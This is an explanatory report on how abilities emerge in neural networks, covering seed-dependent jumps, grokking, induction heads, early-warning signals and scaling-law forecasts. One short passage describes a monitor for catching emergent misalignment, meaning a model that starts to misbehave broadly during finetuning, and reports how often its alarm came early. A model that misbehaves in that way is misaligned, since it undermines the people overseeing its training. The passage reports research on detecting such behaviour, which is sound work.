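| fails | succeeds | 36% | a sudden gain |
| fails | fails | 24% | none, the task looks too hard |
| succeeds | succeeds | 24% | none, the task looks easy |
| succeeds | fails | 16% | a sudden loss |

Each model either has the ability or lacks it, and size changes the odds. Averaging over models hides this and makes every model seem to improve gradually. If only one model of each size is compared, a difference due to chance can be mistaken for a size threshold. Using the same seed at both sizes does not remove the chance difference, since the starting weights of networks of different sizes are unrelated.

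On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks got wider. The average among successful runs rose throughout, so the dip came from fewer runs succeeding.

Zhao and colleagues also scored each sum by the loss on its worst digit, a measure that changes continuously with the model's probabilities. The results on addition still formed two groups, so strict scoring alone does not explain the split.

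In the question task, the groups correspond to two rules. The English rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't", which gives the wrong question here. Both rules fit all the question examples in training. When 90% of the other training sentences had a structure that favours the English rule, most six-layer networks followed it on every test sentence, but some never did. Three-layer networks applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70%.

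To avoid training models from scratch for the MMLU experiment, Zhao and colleagues took trained models and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights. They then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. One scored near zero because it did not give valid answers, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The larger model reached about that level or better with every seed. The split in the smaller model therefore mostly reflects whether it learned to answer in the right format, and the experiment measures how models relearn an ability rather than how they first acquire it.

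The runs whose MMLU scores differed so much had similar training losses, in a single cluster. This seems to conflict with the finding by Du and colleagues that models with equal loss perform alike. Perhaps most of their models were far from the point where gaining an ability depends on chance, but they did not repeat runs with different seeds, so their results cannot confirm this.

### Following ten training runs

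To find out when an ability appears, researchers need to look inside a training run. Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, because versions saved throughout training are available for ten seeds of each size. They dated each ability to the first saved version that gave the right next token the highest probability. The four tasks were:

- copying the last token of a repeated string
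- completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text
- continuing a numbered list
- naming the person who receives something in a sentence about John and Mary

In the copying task, all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, despite the wide variation between seeds.

Choosing the most likely token also imposes a threshold, which can make a gradual change look sudden, so the researchers also recorded the probability of the right token. It stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. These versions are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run, so the change took less than 1% of training, though it may have been gradual within that interval.

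In patching experiments, the researchers found that new attention patterns account for most of the jump. They gave the same prompt to the versions of the model from just before and just after it. They then replaced the earlier version's attention pattern with the later one's, one head at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right token changed. The earlier version kept all its own weights, so it still computed its own values for attention to move. Finally, they replaced the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together. Replacing fewer heads recovered less of the ability.

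In the copying task, these heads included the two parts of an induction circuit. In the task about John and Mary, one head had been attending mostly to the wrong name and switched to the right one.

The experiment supports the view that attention is the bottleneck, as in the small transformers that Gopalani and Hu studied. The earlier model already had almost everything else it needed for the task. However, the researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery, which favours a strong result. They partly addressed this by comparing the most influential heads across copying prompts in the largest models. On average, these sets of heads overlapped nearly five times as much as random sets would, though in one run the overlap was only slightly above chance.

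The main results also concern single prompts. Different prompts for the same task produced jumps at different times, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise more smoothly than the score on any one. The overall loss in the quantisation model is smooth for a similar reason.

Other studies link sudden gains to attention. According to Baherwani and colleagues, Angelica Chen and colleagues saw BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, improve abruptly when particular attention heads learned syntactic structure. Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning improves sharply when induction heads form.

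Earlier training can change when a model learns an ability. Baherwani and colleagues trained models of 160 million weights on artificial sequences before ordinary text. The models then tended to learn sooner how to complete repeated words, but showed no consistent gain on numbered lists. This evidence is weak because the study used only four seeds and the timing varied so much.

### A stricter meaning of emergence

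Krakauer and colleagues would not accept any of these jumps as emergence on the evidence of performance alone. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- adding more parts produces a new internal organisation
- the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition
- the system uses a compressed internal representation
- it finds a small set of building blocks for describing its data
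- abilities from one task carry over to others

In each case, researchers look for a few internal variables that predict the behaviour without reference to individual weights, much as temperature and pressure let us describe a gas without following every molecule.

Krakauer and colleagues have a particular reason to be strict about calling a language model's abilities emergent. In a gas, simple parts produce complex behaviour without anyone adjusting them, whereas training a language model adjusts every weight, using text that already contains a great deal of human knowledge. The resulting ability may amount to a detailed program built piece by piece. Such a program might work only once its last control loop is in place, but Krakauer and colleagues do not count that sudden improvement as emergence.

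An induction circuit could start working suddenly in this way because it needs both of its heads. The patching experiment identifies a cause of the jump, but it doesn't provide the simpler description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. The rotation circuit for modular addition comes closer to such a description, since waves at a few frequencies account for nearly all of the network's answers. Krakauer and colleagues mention one promising case in language models, in which the test loss fell sharply as the network acquired a new syntactic structure.

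### Sudden learning from rewards

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches language models new methods or strengthens ones they already had.

The dispute often turns on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

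pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 0.5% chance of solving it in one attempt (pass@1), but a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128). If reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 90%, the model would seem to have gained an ability, although it could already solve the problem occasionally. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence on both sides of whether such training adds new abilities. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models without it do as well as trained ones, or better, when allowed many attempts. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that long training can extend what a model can do on puzzles where it was originally weak.

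Sun and colleagues tested this on problems the model was unlikely to have seen. They adapted a 2010 computer game, in which players build machines that sort robots by their coloured tapes, and invented a programming language for it. In one family of problems, the program had to accept only tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each.

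The model did not improve when it was rewarded only for fully correct programs. The training method compares 16 attempts at the same problem, and if all of them fail, they get the same reward, so training can't favour one over another. When the reward was the share of test cases passed, the model improved at first but soon stopped, and it still wrote almost no fully correct programs.

Training worked when the researchers used the two rewards in sequence, first giving partial credit and then rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the model eventually solved all the test problems.

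Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but it differs from grokking as Power and colleagues described it, because the model was also failing on its training problems during the wait. It is more like the plateau in learning sparse parity. A simple model of reinforcement learning leads to the same kind of equation. Suppose a single weight z determines the probability p of using the right method, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average reward is p, and its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). If training moves z at a rate equal to this slope, then

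dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

While p is small, this is close to dp/dt = p², the equation for the relevant weights in a network learning a 3-bit parity. If p starts at 0.1%, it takes about 900 units of time to reach 1% but only about 90 more to reach 10%. Starting at 0.001% makes the wait about 100 times as long. This may explain why a first stage with partial credit can help so much.

A sudden rise therefore does not show that the model has just discovered a method, because it may have been using the method more and more often while success was still rare. Failing all 128 attempts also does not prove that the original model could never succeed. Even 128 failures on each of 100 problems would be consistent with an average success rate of about 1 in 4,000. The experiment does show that training can make reliable an ability that was previously absent for practical purposes.

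Training first on problems about matching colour patterns prepared the model for this family, but training on equally hard problems about comparing numbers did not. On a harder family, partial credit never led to a fully correct program.

In a second experiment, the model wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% after roughly 200 steps. It then solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined features that had appeared only separately in training, such as a moving box and gravity. But it failed almost completely on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising that a ball's path repeats exactly. This suggests that training taught it procedures it could recombine, but only within limits.

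### How far this applies to frontier models

We lack multi-seed evidence for frontier models, the most capable at any given time. Zhao and colleagues note that training large models with many seeds is prohibitively expensive. Baherwani and colleagues studied only models with fewer than a billion weights, on elementary tasks. Du and colleagues studied models with up to 32 billion weights, but did only one run at that size.

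The trend in the Pythia models suggests that luck matters less for simple abilities as models grow. The evidence is limited, because ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 25%. Frontier models may also have harder abilities that they can only just learn, and these could vary between seeds, as copying does in small models. Researchers cannot tell from one training run whether a model gained an ability reliably or by luck.

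Successive frontier models usually differ in training data and post-training as well as in size, so a jump in ability between them has several possible causes. Krakauer and colleagues cite an argument that many supposedly emergent abilities result from larger models being better at using examples in the prompt and following instructions. If so, one gradual improvement could raise scores on many tests at once.

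Versions of a frontier model saved during a single training run would show whether an ability appeared abruptly in that run, but estimating how often the same training produces the ability would require more runs.

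## Can a capability be detected inside a network before it shows in behaviour?

In small transformers, researchers can detect part of the copying circuit before the model copies well, and can use it to forecast when copying will improve sharply, because they already know how the circuit works. Several other internal signals change before a network generalises, but no signal that works without such knowledge has yet passed a full test as a forecast.

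### What a useful forecast needs

A signal that rises before generalisation in ten runs out of ten would still be useless if it also rose in runs that never generalise, and successful runs alone cannot rule that out. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) therefore recommends that researchers define the event in advance, for example as accuracy passing a fixed level. They should measure the lead time between alarm and event, and the false-alarm rate on runs where the capability never appears. They should then freeze the rule and apply it to new runs with different settings.

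A run that has not generalised after 10,000 steps might still do so later, so an alarm during that run may be correct. To get runs in which any alarm is false, Howe trains networks whose data or architecture prevents them from acquiring the capability.

A monitor with few false alarms can still give little advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor designed to detect when a language model starts to misbehave broadly during further training. Its false-positive rate was 2%, but in the 24 runs with both an alarm and misbehaviour, the alarm came before the misbehaviour in four, at the same time in 16 and after it in four.

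### Signals that change before grokking

Grokking is a good test case because the network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and measured how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps. Networks with strong oscillations tended to generalise within 10,000 steps. The measure could help researchers drop unpromising settings early, but it doesn't predict when a network will generalise. The main text gives no false-alarm rate, and large learning rates can increase the oscillations without causing grokking.

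Other signals come from the network's internal representations. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, recorded the list of d numbers that a transformer computes just before its output layer, for many examples. If p_k is the share of the variation along the k-th independent direction, the normalised spectral entropy is

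H = −(Σ p_k log p_k) / log d

The entropy equals 1 if the variation is spread evenly over all directions and 0 if it lies along only one. In each of ten runs on addition modulo 97, the entropy fell sharply before the network generalised. The average lead was 1,020 steps, and the networks took about 14,000 steps to generalise.

However, the entropy also fell in networks without attention that never generalised. On the task of combining shuffles, the alarm came early in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict the time left before generalisation, and report errors of 3 to 4%. For held-out runs, the 3% error applies to the last step before generalisation, when almost no time is left to predict. They estimate the uncertainty for an individual run at about 6,000 steps either way.

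Howe reports that Hennick and Corlouer tested spectral indicators on four kinds of transition but gave neither lead times nor false-alarm rates. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) includes controls. Its signal, a gap between two measures of how the weights are changing, shrank in all 12 runs that grokked and in only one of the 24 that did not. But the decline is measured as the ratio of early values to values after grokking, so it can be calculated only once the network has grokked.

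Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, has the broadest evidence. The method takes one training step on batch A and then one on batch B, goes back to the same starting weights, and takes the steps in the opposite order. The commutator defect measures how far apart the two results are:

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

If the gradients were the same everywhere, the order would not matter and the defect D would be zero. D rose before grokking on modular arithmetic, on tracking the depth of nested brackets, and on turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions. On the last task, it gave early warning in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked.

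The alarm is a poor guide to when a network will generalise, though. Two runs on the command task with the same learning rate both triggered the alarm at step 1,500, but one generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu fits a power law between lead time and grokking time that accounts for 99% of the variation on this task. This is weak evidence that the alarm predicts timing, because lead time is grokking time minus alarm time, and the alarm always came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking times ranged from 1,700 to 115,000.

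The rule may also raise false alarms. It requires the defect to reach both ten times its starting level and a value of at least 20, but in earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, the defect grew by a factor of 30 to 50 even in networks that did not grok. The main results don't include a false-alarm rate, but in the intervention experiments, suppressing part of the gradient delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks, so the defect may reflect something that grokking needs.

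### Stages visible only in hindsight

The local learning coefficient, which describes how much of the nearby weight space has almost the same loss, can reveal stages of training that are not visible in the loss. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated it throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights. They smoothed the curve of estimates and treated its plateaus as boundaries between stages.

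| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | which token usually follows another |
| 900 to 6,500 | common longer phrases |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | previous-token heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | induction heads |

The curve also indicated a fifth stage, for which the researchers found no matching change in the model. The method can locate a stage without knowledge of the mechanism, but it does not forecast the next one. During the second stage, the heads that later formed the induction circuit had begun to exchange information before any measurable change in the outputs or attention patterns. This comes closer to an early warning, but the researchers picked out those heads by their later role in the circuit.

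*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests whether the change in free energy, which combines the loss with this coefficient, is related to the time a network takes to grok. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and among these the relationship was weak. On a second task, the relationship was positive or negative depending on how the analysis defined a transition. Even a strong relationship could not have been used to predict grokking, because the calculation uses measurements taken afterwards. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) argues that the coefficient ranks the competing solutions but the dynamics of training determine when a network moves between them, which would make the weak relationship unsurprising.

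### Predicting induction heads from the training settings

Researchers can predict roughly when induction heads will form without looking inside the network at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models on web text with different batch sizes B (passages per update) and context sizes C (tokens per passage). They used repeated random sequences to score how strongly each head acted as an induction head. The best head's score began to climb after about

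U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

updates. For 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23%, and doubling the context size reduces it by 35%. The total number of tokens still rises, since each update uses twice as many. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and the size of the model made no significant difference.

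Whether the heads form at all depends on how text repeats itself. Suppose A was followed by B earlier in a passage, and A now appears again. Aoyama and colleagues call the share of tokens in this position the frequency, and the chance that B follows again the reliability. They trained 60 models on artificial text with different values of each, and fitted this boundary for the formation of induction heads:

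reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For heads to form, B must follow again about 37% of the time at a frequency of 10%, and about 89% of the time at a frequency of 1%. This reliability matters more than frequency. Heads formed at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, but not at a frequency of 90% and a reliability of 10%, although the number of repeated pairs was the same.

The equation for timing has no term for the random seed, so it predicts the same time for every run with the same settings. That may often be accurate enough, since three seeds at each of six settings gave similar times, but the equation cannot predict which runs will be early or late.

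### Forecasting individual runs

Howe tried to predict those differences from the previous-token head, which an induction head needs before it can work. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, changing only the random seed. The event to predict was a copying advantage of 2 nats on repeated random sequences, or about seven times the probability on the right token. The models reached this level between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The predictor was the step at which a first-layer head's score for attending to the previous token reached 0.10.

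The alarms came in almost the same order as the events, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median lead of 975 steps. A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight to do as well as possible, had the same rank correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, so it gave little warning. Howe had planned to compare the loss threshold with the previous-token head by rank correlation alone, so the head's only advantage, its longer lead, was not part of the planned comparison.

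Howe used half of the 30 runs to set the forecast interval at 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The event fell within that interval in all 15 of the other runs. A single forecast for all 30 runs would have needed an interval of 1,750 steps to cover them, compared with 300 here. Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new settings.

| Test | Events inside the interval | False alarms in blocked runs |
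|---|---|---|
| Same settings, held-out seeds | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Blind: wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Blind: different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The blocked runs in the first row were ten models trained without repetition and five with only one layer. The results are good, but the samples are small. A rule that is right for only 75% of runs would still be right for ten out of ten about once in 18 tries.

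The two blind tests also left the pace of learning almost unchanged. When Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, the gap between alarm and event more than doubled, so the fixed interval would have failed. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the event. A new rule therefore places the event between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, and the event fell within this range in all five runs of a third blind test with a new learning rate. The new rule is less precise, however. For an alarm at step 5,400, it gives a range of about 1,350 steps, which is not much narrower than the spread of all 30 original runs.

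### A language built to mislead the alarm

In the first artificial language, each token depended only on the one before it, apart from the repeats. A model could predict the next token from the current one alone, so a previous-token head helped only when the text repeated. Howe then designed a language in which each token depended on the previous two. Previous-token heads now helped with ordinary prediction, and they formed even in models that were blocked from learning to copy. The simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten of these runs.

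A combined rule, which also required the model's copying to have started improving, raised no false alarms. In ten runs that did learn to copy, it ranked the events perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. But this rule is not purely internal, because it requires the first signs of the capability in the model's behaviour.

Language models trained on real text show the same order. In the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 families, previous-token heads formed before copying improved sharply. A version of OLMo-2 saved after 1 billion tokens already had such a head but could not yet copy. The next version Howe reports on was saved after 21 billion tokens, so the lead time can't be measured precisely.

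All this evidence comes from a single-author preprint dated July 2026, and no one appears to have independently replicated it yet. The forecasting experiments cover one capability in two-layer models. Howe registered the plans in advance, but in the project's own public repository rather than with a third party.

### Signals that need no known mechanism

To use this method, researchers must know which capability they expect, which part of its circuit forms first, and how to train similar networks that cannot acquire it. For most capabilities, they know none of the circuit's parts. A general signal would not require this knowledge, and Howe looked for one in 466 grokking runs. A spectral measure that needed no labels seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed on new runs. It gave false positives in networks that could not generalise, and had mostly been detecting the interventions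 used to change the timing of grokking.

Known signals can fail when training conditions change. The total size of the weights predicted grokking well in ordinary runs on images of handwritten digits, but its median advance warning fell to zero when interventions held that size fixed. Rules tuned to avoid false alarms in ordinary training also stopped working when the training method changed.

General measurements are better at predicting whether a training run will fail. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that uses measurements from early in training. On runs held out from its own training, it caught 270 of the 289 that later failed. Most of those it missed had looked normal at first. The classifier does not predict the arrival of a particular capability.

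*Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports a signal that responded to a change in training long before the loss did. However, the thresholds were chosen afterwards, and each condition was run with one seed. In one case the signal preceded an improvement, so an alarm based on it would not have shown whether the change was for better or worse.

The commutator defect is probably the best candidate among the general signals, because it rose before grokking on three different kinds of task. To test it properly, researchers would need to fix the threshold in advance and apply it to many networks that memorise their examples but never generalise. Even if it passed, they could use it only to predict that a network was about to generalise on a task they were already testing, not to discover a capability that nobody had thought to look for.

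## Can smaller or earlier models predict what the next one will do?

Small models can predict a larger model's loss well if researchers train and tune all the models carefully. They predict its score on a particular task less reliably, especially while the small models still do no better than guessing. Researchers also cannot extrapolate a skill that no test measures.

### From compute to loss to score

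The standard method has two steps. Researchers train several small models and fit a curve that relates their loss to their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. For a transformer with N weights trained on D tokens, that number is about 6ND. The usual curve is a power law plus a constant:

L(C) = c + aC^(−b)

Here c is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The researchers then fit another curve that relates loss to the score on a task, for example

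score = p + q · e^(rL)

where p, q and r are constants. The first curve predicts the larger model's loss, and the second converts that loss into a score.

Predicting scores from loss requires a very accurate estimate of the loss at which a skill appears. Suppose the loss is 1.7 + 1.5C^(−0.1), with C in multiples of the smallest model's compute. A skill that appears at a loss of 2.2 takes about 59,000 times the smallest model's compute, while one that appears at 2.3 takes about 9,500 times. An error of 0.1 in the threshold therefore changes the required compute by a factor of about six. Before the threshold, scores may show no trend to fit, as with the exam questions on which the models of Du and colleagues scored no better than guessing.

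The step from compute to loss can fail too. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the curves on models with up to 268 million. The results depended mostly on how thoroughly the researchers had tuned the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate. When they tried four combinations of settings per model size, no power law was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

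A scaling law may therefore appear to fail because the small models were poorly tuned. But Lourie and colleagues warn that even with good tuning, small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss. They recommend using small models mainly to understand how a design behaves as it grows.

### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began. It based the prediction on models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured the loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data.

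OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. This forecast used models with at most a thousandth of the compute and went directly from compute to the pass rate:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its forecasts before training finished. It reports that its forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate and that most of the others were almost as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

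OpenAI fitted the formula only to problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The small models already had the skill in a weak form, so OpenAI's success in forecasting its improvement doesn't show that the formula can predict a new ability.

The report gives Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. In this task, a model judges whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50 loses $85 on average, so taking it is a bad decision even if the person happens to win. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the examples in the prompt include only good bets that won and bad bets that lost. A model can therefore learn the wrong rule, that winning bets are good bets. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed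 the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

On a multiple-choice question, a larger model can assign more probability to the right answer than a smaller model does and still get the question wrong. The table shows an invented example with three models of increasing size.

| Model | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the strongest wrong answer | Result |
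|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | right |
| Medium | 20% | 30% | wrong |
| Large | 60% | 20% | right |

The probability of the right answer rises steadily, but the medium model fails because the probability of a wrong answer has risen even more. This can easily happen, since a model that gets better at interpreting a question may also get better at separating plausible wrong answers from implausible ones.

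In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced this problem through five model families and twelve sets of questions. For each question, they measured how closely models' results followed their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. This share fell to about 40% when they used the probability of the right answer relative to the other options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

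The Brier score is continuous, but it did not solve the problem because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve it either, because whether a model gets a question right depends on the most probable wrong answer to that question, which can't be determined from the average probability of wrong answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of every option on every question. This may be possible, because the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to rise together. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, so the forecasts may be very imprecise.

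### How often the loss predicts the score

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results that Gadre and colleagues had collected on 46 tasks. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies this variety as a major obstacle to extrapolation.

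The trend can also depend on the text used to measure the loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training dataset seemed better than another when researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Two research groups could also get different curves for the same task. On CommonsenseQA, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean trend, perhaps because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices.

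The 39% figure comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. Some irregular results may also have simple causes. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar. The other group's models covered a wider range of losses, and their results did show a trend. Still, Lourie and colleagues make a good case that forecasters should check that a task scales predictably before extrapolating its score.

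Researchers disagree about how much a model's loss reveals about its capabilities. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they learned from the same data, even if their architectures differ. Patel, Reddy and colleagues cite evidence in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) that models with nearly identical loss can differ sharply in their capabilities.

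Different training data could explain some of this disagreement, but not the differences Zhao and colleagues found between seeds at similar training losses. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also notes that post-training often brings out latent abilities, so models with similar compute can perform very differently. It is therefore reasonable to expect models with equal loss to have similar abilities on average, but not to predict a particular score from their loss.

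### Counting very rare successes

A model that scores zero on a task may still be getting better at it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let a model keep attempting each problem until it succeeded once or twice, with a limit of up to 100,000 attempts. If it needed K attempts to succeed r times, they estimated its success rate as r/K.

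They also derived a formula for how this rate should grow. Because every token has to be right, the rate is the product of the token probabilities. If the loss on each token falls towards zero as the same power of the number of weights N, then

success rate = e^(−cN^(−α))

The table uses an invented case with α = 0.5 and a success rate of 1 in 100,000 for the smallest model.

| Size of the model | Success rate per attempt | Average attempts per success | Expected score on 100 problems, one attempt each |
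|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 100,000 | 0 |
| 10 times | 2.6% | 38 | 3 |
| 100 times | 32% | 3 | 32 |
| 1,000 times | 69% | 1.4 | 69 |

An ordinary test would show almost no success at the two smallest sizes, then a large jump. Repeated attempts reveal a smooth curve that starts much earlier.

Hu and colleagues used smaller models to predict the HumanEval score of a model with 2.4 billion weights before training it, and reported that the prediction was off by only 0.05%. However, success on some tasks rose faster than their formula allows, so a forecast from small models would be too low for those tasks. The method also doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, because even a model with no ability at the task will soon pick the right answer by chance.

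### Bringing the onset forward by fine-tuning

Another approach is to fine-tune models, which means training them further on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more examples increase this shift. They could estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning by measuring the shift.

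They described the score of a model with pretraining loss L as

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

The score stays at B until the loss falls below E, then rises in a straight line. For a model fine-tuned on D examples, they modelled the onset as

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

To predict the onset without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They fitted these curves to versions of a 3-billion-weight model saved during training, then checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They counted a forecast as successful if it predicted the loss at onset to within 0.1. With all the saved versions, they succeeded on all four tasks. They then left out the later versions to find out how early they could have made the forecast.

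| Task | Compute needed for the ability, compared with the best model used in the earliest successful forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K school mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Four times the compute is enough to train a model with twice as many weights on twice as much text. That much warning is useful, but Snell and colleagues contrast it with the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's forecast, where small models already had some success. The researchers also knew that the abilities would appear, because they chose tasks on which larger models had already succeeded. A fuller test would include tasks on which the larger models still fail, to see whether the method wrongly predicts success.

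They also tried the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that Llama 2 models almost never solved. The method predicted an onset at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. In that forecast, the losses of the 70-billion-weight model and one more than four times its size differ by only 0.15, so the tolerance of 0.1 in the main experiments is not especially strict.

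### Learning from other models

Researchers can also use models that others have already trained. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared 77 public models from 21 families on common tests. A single general factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and adding two more, which mostly reflected reasoning and programming, raised this to about 97%.

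Within a family, each factor S grew roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ log C + ν

The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently that family turns compute into ability. Ruan and colleagues then used an S-shaped curve to predict scores on harder tasks from these factors. They report accurately predicting several supposedly emergent abilities using data from models weaker than the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. They also used data from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent.

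Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's scores on some tests from its scores on simpler ones, after the model already existed. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's compute, so they had to calculate its factors from the simpler tests. Predicting scores this way can save expensive testing, but a forecast made before training would also have to predict the factors, and a new training method could change the family's efficiency.

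*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the related idea of finding simpler tasks whose scores correlate with the later ability. Patel and colleagues instead use worked solutions to the hard task itself. A model that cannot solve a problem may still rank the right next step highly as it processes an expert's solution. They therefore gave each model such a solution and measured, for example, how highly it ranked the expert's next token, giving more weight to some tokens than others. They obtained 80 measures from a single pass through the text.

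They tested the method on 18 models and six sets of difficult problems in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. On problem sets held out from fitting, rankings based on a combination of the measures had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' true order. For rankings based on loss on ordinary web text, the correlation was only 0.36. No single measure worked well everywhere, and even the best one, chosen with hindsight, reached only 0.62.

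Patel and colleagues also made forecasts during training, which is harder than ranking finished models. From early versions of a model, they predicted its accuracy after up to 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of existing methods. This result is promising, but the method still requires a task with known solutions. The experts in the ranking tests were strong language models, so people would have to write the solutions for a skill beyond every current model.

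### Forecasts and the frontier record

Experts can account for changes that a fitted curve leaves out, such as new training methods, but they can also underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and experienced forecasters, asked about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of very difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a score of 14% for 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on an earlier set of problems. Because the problem sets differ, the 19-point gap is only a rough measure of the error, and one missed forecast doesn't show how accurate experts usually are.

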